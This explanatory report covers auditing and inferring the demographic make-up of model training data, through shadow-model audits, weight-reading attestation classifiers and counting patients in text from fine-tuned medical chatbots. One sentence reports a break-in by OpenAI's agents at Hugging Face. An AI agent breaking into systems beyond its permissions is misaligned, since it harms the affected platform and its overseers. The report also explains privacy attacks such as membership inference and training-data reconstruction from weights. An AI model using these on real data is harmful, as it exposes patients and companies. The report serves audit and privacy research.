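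Making a model fairer can have the same effect. Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, trained models on one demographic group and then trained them further on the other, with a penalty for unequal error rates. On income data, the gap in accuracy that gave away the original group shrank from about 15% to under 4%. Naidu also proves a bound:

advantage ≤ Δ × W

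Here Δ is the largest difference between the groups' error rates, and W, which is at most 1, measures how far apart the two candidate mixes are. If the error rates differ by at most 4 percentage points, the advantage is at most 0.04, and the observer identifies the correct mix at most 52% of the time.

The proof considers only how often the model gives a positive answer, so the bound does not cover an observer who compares probabilities or reads weights. In Naidu's experiments, each training set also came entirely from one group. Still, the result is a problem for regulators who want both a fair model and a way to infer the make-up of its training data, because making the model fairer may make that inference harder.

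### Larger classifiers

Most of the models in these experiments are tiny by current standards. *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2021), a workshop version of the main study, describes a census network with 42 inputs and hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons, which makes about 2,000 weights. The X-ray models used a large pre-trained network to extract features, but the observer had the same network, and only the small network on top of it differed.

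Suri and colleagues also ran a test closer to a real product, in which the trainer built the whole X-ray network from scratch while the observer used only the small networks. The observer still told the mixes apart with 88 to 94% accuracy on average. But on the census data, more complex models seemed to conceal the mix better. Accuracy averaged 87% against simple models, such as linear ones, and 73% against neural networks.

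More recent work uses the same basic method. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025), for example, still relies on shadow models. *QuanText* (2026) notes that most research on inferring the make-up of training data has targeted classifiers, though some now covers image generators and language models.

For a large classifier, cost may limit this method before accuracy does. Shadow models work best when they are about as complex as the target, so each could cost nearly as much to train. If the company spent $100,000 training the target, 50 shadow models for each of two mixes would cost the regulator up to $10 million. Using five per mix would cut that to at most $1 million, but the regulator would make more wrong decisions.

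## A query-only audit for under-represented groups

The experiments so far assume an observer who knows which two mixes to choose between. An outsider investigating an uncooperative company won't know how its training data is skewed. *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts* (Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2022) presents a check for groups that are under-represented in the training set. It is meant for researchers and journalists who can query a commercial model but can't see its weights or data.

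Companies often give outsiders little access even after something has gone wrong. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers had six days and seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. Some auditors go to court instead. *Access Denied* (2025) mentions a 2021 audit of a risk-scoring algorithm at the US immigration agency, for which the auditors obtained individual records through court orders.

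An outsider with query access can already measure whether a model makes more mistakes on women than on men. But the company can reply that the task is inherently harder on women's data. Evidence that women were missing from the training data is harder to dismiss, because the company could have chosen different data.

### What the auditor has to know

Juarez and colleagues define the audit as a game much like Suri and Evans's, except that the auditor has less information. The auditor knows the normative population, which the company should have used, but not the skewed one it may have used instead.

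In this kind of skewed population, only the groups' shares are wrong. For example, the women in the data are typical of women in general, but there are too few of them.

The auditor also has to know the learning algorithm, its settings and the number of training records. Juarez and colleagues argue that outsiders can often work these out from patents, white papers and product documentation. The number of records seems to matter least. When they repeated an experiment on face photos using an eighth of the data, the audit still worked almost perfectly, but it failed with a sixteenth.

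A wrong guess about the algorithm could reduce accuracy more. With badly matched shadow models, the average accuracy of the query-only test by Suri and colleagues fell as low as 56%.

The auditor can also use data from the wrong population. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) trained an income model on census records from California and then measured its fairness on records from other states. The true difference between the sexes in the rate of high-income predictions was 0.01, but the estimates were off by 0.13 on average. That audit measured fairness, but an auditor checking composition who compares a Californian model with shadow models trained on Utah records could similarly mistake differences between the states for a fault in the company's data.

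### How the audit works

Suppose a model predicts whether people have a high income, and its training data should be half men and half women. The audit has four steps.

1. The auditor trains a shadow model on data that is half men and half women.
2. The auditor sends batches of test records, for which it knows the right answers, to the shadow model and to the company's model, and notes how accurate each model is on each batch.
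3. The auditor trains a second, very simple model, called the attack model, to tell from the accuracy on a batch which of the two models produced the answers.
4. The auditor tests the attack model on new records from men and from women separately, and subtracts its success rate on women from its success rate on men. The result is the audit's score.

Two models trained on the same population differ by chance, so the auditor needs to know what scores to expect from a compliant company. It repeats the four steps many times, replacing the company's model with its own model trained on balanced data. Juarez and colleagues set the rejection threshold so that 10% of these control runs exceed it, giving a false reject rate of 10%.

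One shadow model per run was enough, and adding more did not noticeably help. But each control run requires two newly trained models, so 100 control runs require 200 models.

### Why the score compares two groups

Juarez and colleagues explain the method by overfitting, a model's tendency to do better on records close to its training data than on others. Suppose that both models are right 95% of the time on records close to a training record and 75% of the time on the rest. Suppose also that, because the company trained only on men, 60% of new men's records and 20% of women's are close to a record in its training data. For the shadow model, which trained on half as many men, 40% of each group's records are close to a training record.

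The simplest attack model guesses "company" whenever an answer is right and "shadow" whenever it is wrong. Its success rate is

½ + ½ × (a − b) × (f − g)

where a and b are the models' accuracy close to and away from training records, and f and g are the shares of test records that lie close to a training record of the company's model and of the shadow model. For men this gives 52%, and for women 48%. These differences are small, but the auditor can make them clearer by judging whole batches of answers at once.

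Over men and women together, the attack model is right 50% of the time, no better than chance, even though the company's training data contains no women. Its above-chance accuracy on men and below-chance accuracy on women cancel out, so the audit doesn't rely on overall accuracy.

Another weakness of overall success is that any difference between the two training populations can raise it. In one experiment, the attack model was 97% accurate at distinguishing income models trained on Californians from those trained on people from Michigan. That result shows the populations differ, but not that either dataset left out a group.

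Overfitting is probably only part of the explanation. *Distribution inference risks* (Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues, 2022) identifies three reasons why a model reveals the mix of its training data. One is that the training set is finite. Another is that the best prediction can depend on the mix. If women earn less than men in the same job and the model's inputs don't include sex, its best prediction for a person in that job depends on the share of women in the training data. The third is that a model may be too simple to fit the data, in which case its errors depend on which kinds of records were most common in training.

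More data reduces only the first of these effects. This helps auditors, because commercial models often train on far more records than the models in these experiments did. Suri and colleagues also found, using their own test on celebrity photos, that the mix was easy to infer after a single pass through the training data and harder once the models began to overfit.

### Results on income and medicine

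Juarez and colleagues tested the audit on models that predict income from 2018 Californian census records. They trained the audited models on data with different shares of men and repeated each experiment 100 times. The table also shows a naive audit, which checks only whether the model is more accurate on men than on women.

The AUC is the probability that a model trained on skewed data gets a higher score than one trained on balanced data, so 50% is no better than guessing. The detection rate is the share of skewed models that the audit catches at a false reject rate of 10%.

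| Men in the training data | AUC, full audit | Detection, full audit | AUC, naive audit | Detection, naive audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 98% | 61% | 10% |
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 11% | 0% |
| 80% | 71% | 41% | under 1% | 0% |
| 70% | 59% | 24% | under 1% | 0% |
| 60% | 50% | 15% | 0% | 0% |

The full audit is very good at detecting that a company left women out of its training data entirely, but it often misses cases where the company included too few. It flags 41% of models trained on data that is 80% men. At 60% men it flags 15%, hardly more than the 10% of balanced models it flags by mistake.

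The audit catches only a quarter of the models trained on data that is 70% men (second-to-last row), even though that share is well outside a regulator's acceptance window of 40 to 60%. The result in the last row would not concern such a regulator, since a 60% share is compliant.

The results were similar for models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, even though these were trained on about 600 patients rather than 44,000 people. As the share of white patients fell from 100% to 60% and that of Asian patients rose, the detection rate fell from 100% to 82%, 38%, 24% and then 12%. Juarez and colleagues summarise their results as an AUC of 80 to 100%, but in these two experiments the AUC was in that range only when the under-represented group made up 10% of the data or less.

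### When a simple accuracy gap works better

The naive audit fails on the income data because the models were usually more accurate on women, even when the training data included few women. When men made up 80% of the training data, accuracy was 77.5% on men and 80.3% on women. An auditor who assumed that the group with lower accuracy was under-represented would have wrongly concluded that the company had too few men in its data.

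However, the accuracy gap is still informative when the AUC is near zero, because it ranks skewed and balanced models almost perfectly, but in reverse. An auditor could learn which way to read the gap by training some models on deliberately skewed data. Suri and Evans's threshold test uses shadow models in this way, so it should do better than the naive audit in the table, although Juarez and colleagues describe the two as comparable.

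The naive audit beat the full one on UTKFace, a collection of face photos. Juarez and colleagues trained models to recognise gender using only the white faces in the collection. The models classified 85% of white people correctly and 79% of others, so the gap in accuracy happened to indicate which group was missing. The naive audit detected 99% of these models and the full audit 64%. On a collection of celebrity photos, with old people left out of the training data, both audits detected nearly every skewed model.

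The naive audit's success therefore depends on which group is easier to classify. The auditor can roughly judge this from its shadow model, trained on balanced data. If that model is equally accurate on both groups and the company's model is not, the company's accuracy gap deserves attention whatever the full audit finds.

### A different kind of skew

An audit for under-represented groups should not flag training data just because it is unusual in some other way. To check this, Juarez and colleagues kept the training data at half young and half old faces but took the faces from two collections instead of one. The audit flagged 8% of the resulting models, close to the 10% expected by chance.

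Some of these models had failed to learn the task at all. The attack model could recognise them easily, but equally well on young and old faces, so the score stayed low. This suggests that faults affecting both groups alike don't raise the score, although it was a single experiment and a fairly easy case.

A fault that affects only one group, such as wrong labels on many of the women's records, would be a harder test. The company's model would do worse on women than the shadow model does, just as it would if women were missing from the training data. The auditor would have no obvious way to distinguish the two cases, so a company accused of leaving women out might truthfully deny it.

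### What a positive result is worth

A high audit score means that the company's model differs from a balanced one in the way that missing women would explain. The score also depends on the algorithm and the data, so the auditor can't convert it into the percentage of women in the training data. A company can't use a low score as proof of compliance either, since most models trained on data that is 80% men would get one.

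Duddu and colleagues reject the method for attestation because it covers only departures from a balanced mix, makes too many errors and does not withstand a dishonest company. The first objection applies more to the experiments than to the definition, which allows any normative population. The second follows from the table.

On the third, Juarez and colleagues reply that a company can't reliably detect the audit, because the auditor sends a normal number of ordinary queries. But a company could falsify its answers to everyone, or to customers it suspects. Goyal and colleagues tested how well auditors could detect a developer passing off a model's response to one input as its response to another. Access to the model's inner layers helped most, but a query-only auditor doesn't have it.

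Even when the company is honest, the value of a positive result depends on how common skewed training data is, which Juarez and colleagues did not try to measure. Suppose a journalist audits 200 income models, 20 of them trained on data that was 80% men and the rest on balanced data. The audit detects 41% of the 20 skewed models, or about 8. It also flags 10% of the 180 balanced models, or 18. If the journalist wrote about all 26 flagged companies, 18 of the stories would be wrong.

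The audit would benefit more from violations being common than from their being severe. If the 20 companies had left women out entirely, the audit would catch nearly all of them, but 18 of about 38 stories would still be wrong. If 100 companies used data that was 80% men, the audit would flag 41 models correctly and 10 incorrectly.

The journalist could raise the pass mark until only 1% of control runs exceeded it. This would cut the 18 false alarms to about 2, but would also lose some of the 8 correct findings. It would also require many more control runs, because the top 1% of the current 100 is a single run.

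A positive result is therefore better for deciding which companies to investigate than for accusing them. An EU market surveillance authority, for example, could follow up by using its right to see the training data.

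## A classifier that reads a model's weights to check a claimed share

Juarez and colleagues designed their audit for companies that don't cooperate. But a company seeking approval for a product has a reason to help its regulator, and Duddu and colleagues built a check that relies on that cooperation. The company hands over the model's weights, and a classifier reads them to predict whether the training data had the required share of, for example, women.

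The technique comes from the attacks described earlier, but auditing is harder. The intruder in the guessing game chooses between two known mixes, such as 50% and 20% women. A regulator that requires 50% has to tell that share apart from every other share, higher or lower. The regulator also needs to be right more often. Guessing correctly three times out of four is useful to an intruder, but a regulator with that record would misjudge a quarter of the companies it checked.

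While the victim of an attack wants to keep the mix of its training data secret, a company under audit wants a particular answer, and a dishonest company may tamper with its model to get it.

### How the check works

Suppose the regulator requires 50% women in the training data of a model that reads hand X-rays.

1. The regulator gathers labelled scans of its own, from the same population as the company's, and sets some of them aside for testing.
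2. From the rest, it draws many training sets with known shares of women, from 20% to 80% in steps of ten points.
3. It trains a shadow model on each set, using the same design as the company's model.
4. It trains the attestation classifier on the first-layer weights of the shadow models, telling it which models have a compliant share.
5. It trains more models on the scans it set aside, runs the classifier on them and chooses a pass mark.
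6. It feeds the first-layer weights of the company's model to the classifier. The company passes if the score is above the pass mark.

The regulator never sees the company's scans.

Duddu and colleagues use only the first layer because of a test by Suri and Evans, who ranked a network's layers by how much they reveal. For each layer, Suri and Evans looked for an input that made the number of active neurons differ as much as possible between models trained on two mixes. They then measured how accurately the two groups of models could be distinguished by that number alone. For the share of women in census data, accuracy was 62% with the first layer, 58% with the second and 56% with the third. On the X-ray models, the first two layers were almost equal. On the citation networks, the third layer did best, with 98% against 93% for the first, so a check that uses only the first layer may miss some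 evidence there.

### Ignoring the order of the neurons

Like the earlier weight-reading classifiers, this one has to ignore the order of the neurons in a layer. The 32 neurons in the first layer of the census model can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ equivalent orders. According to the survey *Inference Attacks* (2024), having so many equivalent orders is one likely reason the earliest form of property inference worked poorly on neural networks. Removing the dependence on order raised the lowest accuracy by 30 percentage points and the highest by 27.

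The solution comes from *Deep Sets* (2017), which gives a general recipe for learning from collections whose order doesn't matter:

score = ρ(φ(w₁) + φ(w₂) + … + φ(wₖ))

Here w₁ is the list of the first neuron's weights, w₂ is the second neuron's list, and so on. The function φ summarises each neuron, and ρ turns the sum of the summaries into a score. Both are small neural networks trained on the shadow models.

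As a simplified example, suppose φ returns 1 if a neuron puts a large weight, positive or negative, on the input for a person's sex, and 0 otherwise. Three neurons with weights of 0.9, 0.1 and −0.7 on that input give 1, 0 and 1. These add up to 2 in any order, and ρ is trained to classify that sum as more typical of balanced or skewed training data. The order of the weights within each neuron's list still matters, because φ identifies the weight for sex by its position.

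### Why the window is twenty points wide

Duddu and colleagues first trained the classifier to recognise an exact share. They measured its performance by the AUC, here the probability that it scores a compliant model higher than a non-compliant one, and considered 85% or more good. On the X-rays, the AUC was 80% for a required share of 50% women and 68% for a required share of 60%. When they also accepted shares ten percentage points above or below the required one, the AUC rose to 86% and 87%, respectively.

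The wider window makes the average case easier. With X-ray shares running from 20 to 80%, the average gap between a compliant and a non-compliant model grows from 20 points to 25. Borderline cases are no easier, because the classifier now has to tell 60% from 70% instead of 50% from 60%.

Widening the window was not enough for the census data. At a required share of 50%, the AUC rose only from 55% to 65% for women and from 57% to 65% for white people. It fell at six of the 18 intermediate census shares, for example from 95% to 81% at a required share of 10% women. The paper nevertheless used the wider window for all the intermediate shares and kept exact matches only for 0% and 100%, where the classifier made no mistakes.

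### How often compliant models pass

The table shows the percentage of compliant models that pass when the false accept rate is 5%. Passing 5% of all models at random would give the same false accept rate, so an entry of 5% means the check is no better than chance.

| Required share | Women, hand X-rays | Women, census | White people, census |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | not tested | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | not tested | 49% | 21% |
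| 20% | 96% | 70% | 75% |
| 30% | 99% | 23% | 22% |
| 40% | 87% | 12% | 14% |
| 50% | 53% | 13% | 10% |
| 60% | 39% | 15% | 13% |
| 70% | 98% | 12% | 5% |
| 80% | 95% | 59% | 65% |
| 90% | not tested | 60% | 35% |
| 100% | not tested | 100% | 100% |

The citation networks, where the composition is the average number of links per paper, show a similar pattern. All compliant models passed when the required average was 9 or 17, the two ends of the range, but only 24% passed when it was 11.

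Duddu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the first-layer weights, which differ more at the extremes. The design of the test probably contributes too. On the X-rays, each of the windows around 20, 30, 70 and 80% extends to one end of the tested range, so the classifier only has to rule out shares on the other side, and at least 95% of compliant models pass. The windows around 40, 50 and 60% have non-compliant shares on both sides, and 87, 53 and 39% of compliant models pass, respectively.

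The 98% pass rate for a required share of 70% women therefore depends on the experiment including no models trained on data with 90% women. Suri and Evans, whose datasets the experiment uses, left out such shares because the X-ray collection was too small to provide usable training sets for them. A real company could easily have 90% women in its data.

The check is weakest when the regulator requires a balanced share. Suppose 100 suppliers apply, and 60 meet a required share of 50% women. At a false accept rate of 5%, the regulator approves 2 of the 40 non-compliant suppliers. It also approves 32 of the compliant suppliers if the models read X-rays, but only 8 if they predict income from census data. In the census case, it rejects 52 compliant suppliers, and 2 of its 10 approvals are still wrong.

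The regulator could instead limit the false reject rate to 5%. It would then approve 57 of the 60 compliant suppliers, but also 14 of the 40 non-compliant ones for X-rays and 31 of the 40 for census data. Making the two error rates equal would put each at 21% for X-rays and 41% for census data.

A false accept rate of 5% is an average over all non-compliant shares. A company with 30% women is presumably more likely to pass than one with 20%, and those that fall just short may well be the most common non-compliant companies.

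The perfect results at 0 and 100% are still useful, even though no regulator would require 0% women. A model that passes the check for 0% was almost certainly trained only on men, so the regulator can reject it. A company could avoid this rejection by including 10% women in its training data.

For X-rays, a classifier that estimates the share directly might do much better. Suri and Evans trained one to estimate the share of women, and its typical error was 3 points. If such errors follow a bell curve, a regulator who accepted estimates from 35 to 65% would pass about 94% of models trained on 40% women and about 6% of those trained on 30%. They also found that, on X-rays, a classifier trained to estimate shares was about 15 percentage points better at choosing between two given shares than one trained only to choose. The attestation classifier is also trained on models from every share, but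 it learns only whether each is compliant, not by how much it misses. Estimating the share directly would not fix the census check, because the typical error there was 23 points.

### Companies that alter their models

Duddu and colleagues also tested models that a dishonest company had altered to pass, and these often did pass. Adding altered models to the classifier's training data helped in most cases.

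After this training, the false accept rate for altered models was zero on the citation networks, whatever the required average. On the X-rays, it was 2% or less in six of the seven windows and 25% in the window around 60% women. The rate was much higher on the census data, where it was at least 5% in 16 of 22 windows and reached 35% in two. It was 22% for a required share of 50% women and 11% for a required share of 50% white people.

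They conclude that the check is now robust. Their results support this for the citation networks and most of the X-ray windows, but not for the census data, where the check passes far more altered models than the 5% they allow for honest, non-compliant ones. At a required share of 50% women, the retrained check passes 14% of honest, compliant census models and 22% of altered, non-compliant ones. The two figures may use different pass marks, but taken at face value, they mean that a census company would have a better chance of passing by cheating than by complying.

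The extra training also makes more honest companies fail the check. For X-rays with a required share of 50% women, the pass rate for compliant models falls from 53% to 43%, and for a required share of 60% it falls from 39% to 26%. The researchers consider the loss small because the AUC hardly changes, going from 86% to 84% at a required share of 50%. But the AUC covers every possible pass mark, including lenient ones that a regulator would never use, so it can hardly change even when there is a serious loss at a strict pass mark.

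Resistance to one kind of alteration also doesn't show that the classifier can withstand other ways of cheating. For example, repeating each woman's record several times in the training data hides the original mix without any change to the finished model. Two of the researchers, Duddu and Asokan, later co-wrote *Laminator*, which calls distribution inference "unreliable and ineffective for auditing" and cites their earlier experiments as part of the evidence.

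### What the check costs

The check needs little computation. On a single Nvidia A100, a processor common in data centres, Duddu and colleagues trained 1,000 shadow models in 50 minutes for the census data, 123 minutes for the citation networks and 173 minutes for the X-rays. Training ten attestation classifiers took another 6, 12 and 200 minutes respectively, so the X-ray check took a little over six hours in all. Training 1,000 shadow models for each of the seven X-ray shares would take about 20 hours, and a regulator could divide that work among several processors.

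The regulator can use the same classifier on many companies' models. If it changes the required share, it has to train a new classifier, but it can reuse the shadow models because they already cover the other shares.

However, the companies' models have to take the same inputs, because the classifier takes a fixed number of weights from each neuron. For the X-ray models, those inputs are features from a large pre-trained network. If two companies use different pre-trained networks, the regulator needs a separate set of shadow models for each. These shadow models take little computation to train because only the small network on top needs training. If a company trained its whole network from scratch, the regulator would need much more computation.

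### What the weights reveal about patients

The regulator is supposed to learn nothing about the training data except whether it is compliant. The scans stay with the company, but the weights contain information about them. Anyone who has the weights can also run and copy the model, which may concern a company more than what the weights reveal about the scans.

A model's weights can reveal where a company got its data. *idSCD* (2026) presents a method for identifying which datasets a model learned from and tests it on classifiers of emotion, native language and medical text. It warns that the method could expose commercially sensitive information. It also advises treating the results as statistical evidence rather than proof in compliance settings, and this advice applies to the attestation classifier too.

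Membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training set, is a greater risk to patients. If a model learned only from scans taken at a cancer clinic, a positive result means the person was a patient there. Domingo-Ferrer explains how to extend the test to an unknown attribute. The attacker makes several versions of a person's record, each with a different diagnosis, and tests which was in the training set.

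Researchers disagree about whether having the weights makes it much easier to tell if a record was in the training data. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) cites an earlier result that the best attack depends mainly on the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is for a given record. An attacker can work out the loss from queries, so the weights should add little. But Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, showed that this result does not hold for models trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, and that the best attack on these models needs the weights. Their finding settles the theoretical question, but not how much a real attacker would gain. *LeakBoost* (2026) describes an attack that uses the weights and lists outside audits as one setting where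 it could be used. It adds that the attack may fail if the model generalises well or if training included privacy protection.

An attacker can sometimes recover training examples from the weights. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) did this for two small networks, each trained on 500 images. The weights of a fully trained network satisfy an equation that involves its training examples, and the method searches for examples that fit. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) applies the same method to small classifiers that work on features from a pre-trained network, which is how the X-ray models are built. The search produces 25,000 to 50,000 candidate examples per model, most of which must be wrong or duplicates if the training set is much smaller.

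The X-ray models are probably harder targets than the networks in the 2022 experiments, which trained on their 500 images a million times, until they classified every one correctly. The X-ray models trained on a few thousand scans 100 times.

Duddu and colleagues reply that a regulator following the agreed procedure would not attempt other kinds of inference, but a regulator could complete the procedure as agreed and then run a membership test on the weights it still holds. To prevent this, patients would have to rely on the law or on an agreement that the regulator will delete the weights after the check.

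The company could also protect patients by training with differential privacy. The check is expected to work at least as well on such a model, because distribution inference improved in earlier experiments when the shadow models were trained with the same noise. But the noise would probably make the X-ray model less accurate.

A regulator might not need the weights. In tests that each compared a balanced mix with one other mix, the query-only method of Suri and colleagues was right 94.5% of the time on X-rays, against 95.2% for a classifier that read the weights. For the share of white people in census data, it was right 84% of the time, against 75% for the classifier. Nobody has yet shown that the method can check whether a share falls within an acceptable range. If it could, the company could keep its weights private, but the regulator would need assurance that the model it queries is the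 one on sale.

### Whether the regulator has the right data

The check assumes that the regulator's data come from the same distribution as the company's. The researchers ensured this in their experiments by splitting each public dataset in two and giving one part to each side, so the "regulator" had X-rays from the same collection as the "company", with the same kind of labels.

A real regulator would have to find scans elsewhere, perhaps from different machines or from patients who are older or more often ill. These differences also affect the weights, and the classifier could mistake them for a difference in the share of women.

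Suri and Evans repeated the census experiment under stricter conditions. In the original version, incidental differences had helped the classifier because they happened to coincide with the share of women. Differences between a regulator's data and a company's would be more likely to mislead the classifier than to help it.

None of these experiments measured how quickly accuracy falls as the two sides' data diverge. The closest evidence is a test by Suri and colleagues of their query-only method on celebrity photos. When the observer used a pre-trained network and the trainer did not, average accuracy fell from 85% to 71%, even though both sides' photos came from the same collection.

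Before relying on the check, a regulator could train the classifier on shadow models built with data from one group of hospitals, then test it on models built with another group's data, using known shares of women. If the classifier fails on the second group, it will probably fail on the company's model too.

Finding enough scans may be harder than training the models. In the X-ray experiments by Suri and Evans, each of the observer's training sets contained 1,800 scans. To build one set of that size with 80% women and another with 80% men, a regulator needs at least 1,440 scans of each sex, and more for testing. Commercial training sets are often larger than the 3,600 scans the "company" used. This may make the regulator's task harder, because Hartmann and colleagues found, on synthetic data, that models trained on more records revealed less about the mix.

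Hand X-rays are common enough for a regulator to collect a few thousand. But for a rare disease, the company and its partner hospitals may hold most of the existing scans, so the regulator could not build the check without asking for the data the company wants to keep private.

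## Estimating group shares from fine-tuned language models

A regulator needs its own data to check a classifier, because a classifier only returns labels or probabilities and the regulator has to learn how these vary with the make-up of the training data. A language model also generates text that resembles its training data. If a company trained a medical chatbot on conversations with patients, an auditor could have the model generate new conversations and count how many of the patients are women.

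Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, tested how accurate such a count would be. Their benchmark, PropInfer, uses ChatDoctor, a public collection of conversations in which patients describe symptoms and doctors reply. Like most work on classifiers, the paper treats the estimate as a leak of confidential information.

Few companies would build such a chatbot from scratch. Most would take a base model that another developer has pretrained on a large amount of general text and fine-tune it, meaning train it further, on their own smaller dataset. PropInfer tries to estimate the share of women in the fine-tuning dataset.

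### Training on answers or on whole dialogues

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. The training loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Huang and colleagues compared two common ways of fine-tuning, which count different tokens:

whole dialogue: loss = −Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

answers only: loss = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

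Here t₁, t₂ and so on are all the tokens in the conversation, x is the patient's message with any instructions, and the y tokens are the doctor's reply.

Suppose a patient writes, "I'm pregnant and my ankles are swollen", and the doctor recommends rest. A model trained on the whole dialogue has to predict the word "pregnant", so it learns how often patients are pregnant. A model trained only on the answers receives the word as input but has to predict only the advice, so it does not learn how often such patients occur, although some replies still hint at the patient's sex.

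Answers-only training is the usual choice for a chatbot that answers questions. Whole-dialogue training suits a product that also helps patients finish their own messages. A medical chatbot is therefore more likely to be trained on answers only, which is the harder case for an auditor.

### Counting patients and counting words

The simpler method needs only query access. The auditor sends the model a neutral opening, such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", and lets it continue. Huang and colleagues generated 2,000 texts from each of three openings and had another model, GPT-4o, label each patient as female, male or unclear. They discarded the unclear cases and averaged the share of female patients over the three openings.

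The second method uses shadow models, as in the work on classifiers. The auditor fine-tunes copies of the same base model on its own dialogues, training five or six models at each share of women from 20 to 80%, in steps of ten points. It generates about 100,000 texts per opening from each model and finds the words whose frequency best tracks the share. It then trains another model to estimate the share from those word frequencies.

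To test both methods, the researchers fine-tuned three open base models of about seven or eight billion parameters: Llama-1, Pythia and Llama-3. They drew three datasets of 6,500 dialogues for each true share of women (30, 50 and 70%), which made nine target models for each base model and type of training. The table gives the average error in percentage points. The last row shows the error of an auditor who ignores the model and always answers 50%.

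| Base model and method | Answers only: 30% women | 50% | 70% | Whole dialogue: 30% women | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, counting patients | 36.5 | 15.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Llama-1, word frequencies | 11.4 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 0 | 6.6 |
| Pythia, counting patients | 46.8 | 23.5 | 10.3 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| Pythia, word frequencies | 22.0 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
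| Llama-3, counting patients | 23.6 | 5.8 | 14.0 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3, word frequencies | 8.3 | 7.3 | 10.7 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Always answering 50% | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

With whole-dialogue training, counting patients works very well. For Llama-3, the estimate is off by about one percentage point. An estimate from 6,000 real dialogues drawn at random from the same mix would typically still be off by about half a point. The auditor also needs few queries, as 500 generated texts brought the average error for Llama-3 below two points.

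With answers-only training, counting patients gives a larger average error than always answering 50% for all three base models. Using word frequencies does better, with an average error of about 9 points for Llama-1 and Llama-3 and 13 for Pythia, but always answering 50% also gives an error of 13. The true shares of 30, 50 and 70% were all among the shares used to train the shadow models, so the word-frequency method may be less accurate on other shares, such as 36%.

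A regulator that accepts shares of 40 to 60% could rely on the whole-dialogue estimates except near those limits. The answers-only estimates would often mislead it.

Both sets of results come from favourable data, because the researchers kept only conversations in which the patient's sex was clear. In a real collection, many patients would not reveal their sex. If women revealed it more often than men, perhaps by mentioning pregnancy, the count would overstate women's share.

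### The influence of the base model

The base models generated more female patients than male ones: 63% female for Llama-3, 64% for Llama-1 and 68% for Pythia. Huang and colleagues suggest that answers-only training leaves much of this bias in place, which would explain why the errors are largest when the true female share is 30%. At that share, Llama-1's estimates averaged about 67%, close to its base model's 64%. Pythia's averaged about 77%, well above its base model's 68%, so the bias can't fully explain the errors.

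Overestimating a group's share could let a non-compliant company pass. If the Llama-3 estimates for data with 30% women were also too high, they averaged about 54%, and a regulator would have mistaken the data for nearly balanced.

The words the second method selected show how much less evidence answers-only training leaves. For Llama-1 trained on whole dialogues, the best words included "his", "her" and "female", whose frequencies followed the share of women almost perfectly. For Llama-3 trained on answers only, they included "cigarette", "quit" and "nifedipine", a blood pressure drug, all less frequent when the data had more women. These words presumably come from advice to men. They indicate the share of women only if men in the auditor's data smoke and have high blood pressure about as often as men in the company's data. Huang and colleagues met this condition by taking the auditor's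 and the company's dialogues from the same collection.

The auditor also has to know which base model the company used. The researchers tested this by training shadow models from Llama-3 and using them on fine-tuned versions of Llama-1. With answers-only training, the error at true shares of 30% and 70% rose from about 7 percentage points to about 20, which is no better than always answering 50%. With whole-dialogue training, the mismatch made little difference. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026), which tests whether particular documents were in a training set, also assumes that the auditor of a fine-tuned model can query the base model.

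Shadow models also require much more computation here than for small classifiers. Each took 1.5 to 3 hours to fine-tune on two graphics processors, and generating 100,000 texts took another 2 to 5 hours on one processor. At those rates, 35 shadow models with 300,000 texts each would take one processor roughly 300 to 700 hours.

An auditor who can read the weights of both the base model and the fine-tuned one could instead use the method in *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). It blends the two sets of weights in varying proportions to imitate the stages of fine-tuning, and measures at each stage how strongly sample records from each category would push the model towards its final weights. Categories whose records push harder probably made up more of the training data. The average error was about 5 percentage points for BERT and 10 for GPT-2, two small older models, compared with 15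 when assuming equal shares. The tests used categories such as news topics and review ratings, so the method remains untested on patients' sex.

### Shares of diagnoses

PropInfer also covers three diagnoses in models fine-tuned on 50,000 dialogues: mental disorders (5.1% of the dialogues), digestive disorders (12.7%) and childbirth (10.6%). Patients and doctors both discuss the diagnosis, so answers-only training should hide it less than it hides the patient's sex. For mental and digestive disorders, estimates from counting were off by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points with whole-dialogue training and by 1.4 to 3.9 with answers-only training.

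These errors look small partly because the shares are small. For mental disorders, Pythia's estimate was off by 1.8 or 1.9 points after fine-tuning, depending on the type of training. The base model, which had never seen the dialogues, was also off by 1.8 points. A small error alone therefore doesn't show that the estimate came from the company's data. An auditor should run the same count on the base model to see whether fine-tuning changed the result.

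Childbirth was harder to estimate, with errors of 4.6 to 8 percentage points on a true share of 10.6%. Before fine-tuning, only 0.3% of Llama-3's generated patients had a childbirth concern, and Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training had suppressed the topic. Asking a model directly for the share did not help. Llama-1's answer happened to be almost exactly right for digestive disorders but was off by 9 points for childbirth.

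### Inferring a pretraining mixture

PropInfer recovers facts about datasets of 6,500 or 50,000 dialogues used to fine-tune small open models. It does not show that anyone could recover the make-up of the far larger body of text used to pretrain a leading commercial model. Other methods exist for pretraining data, but they mostly estimate the proportions of languages, subjects and sources.

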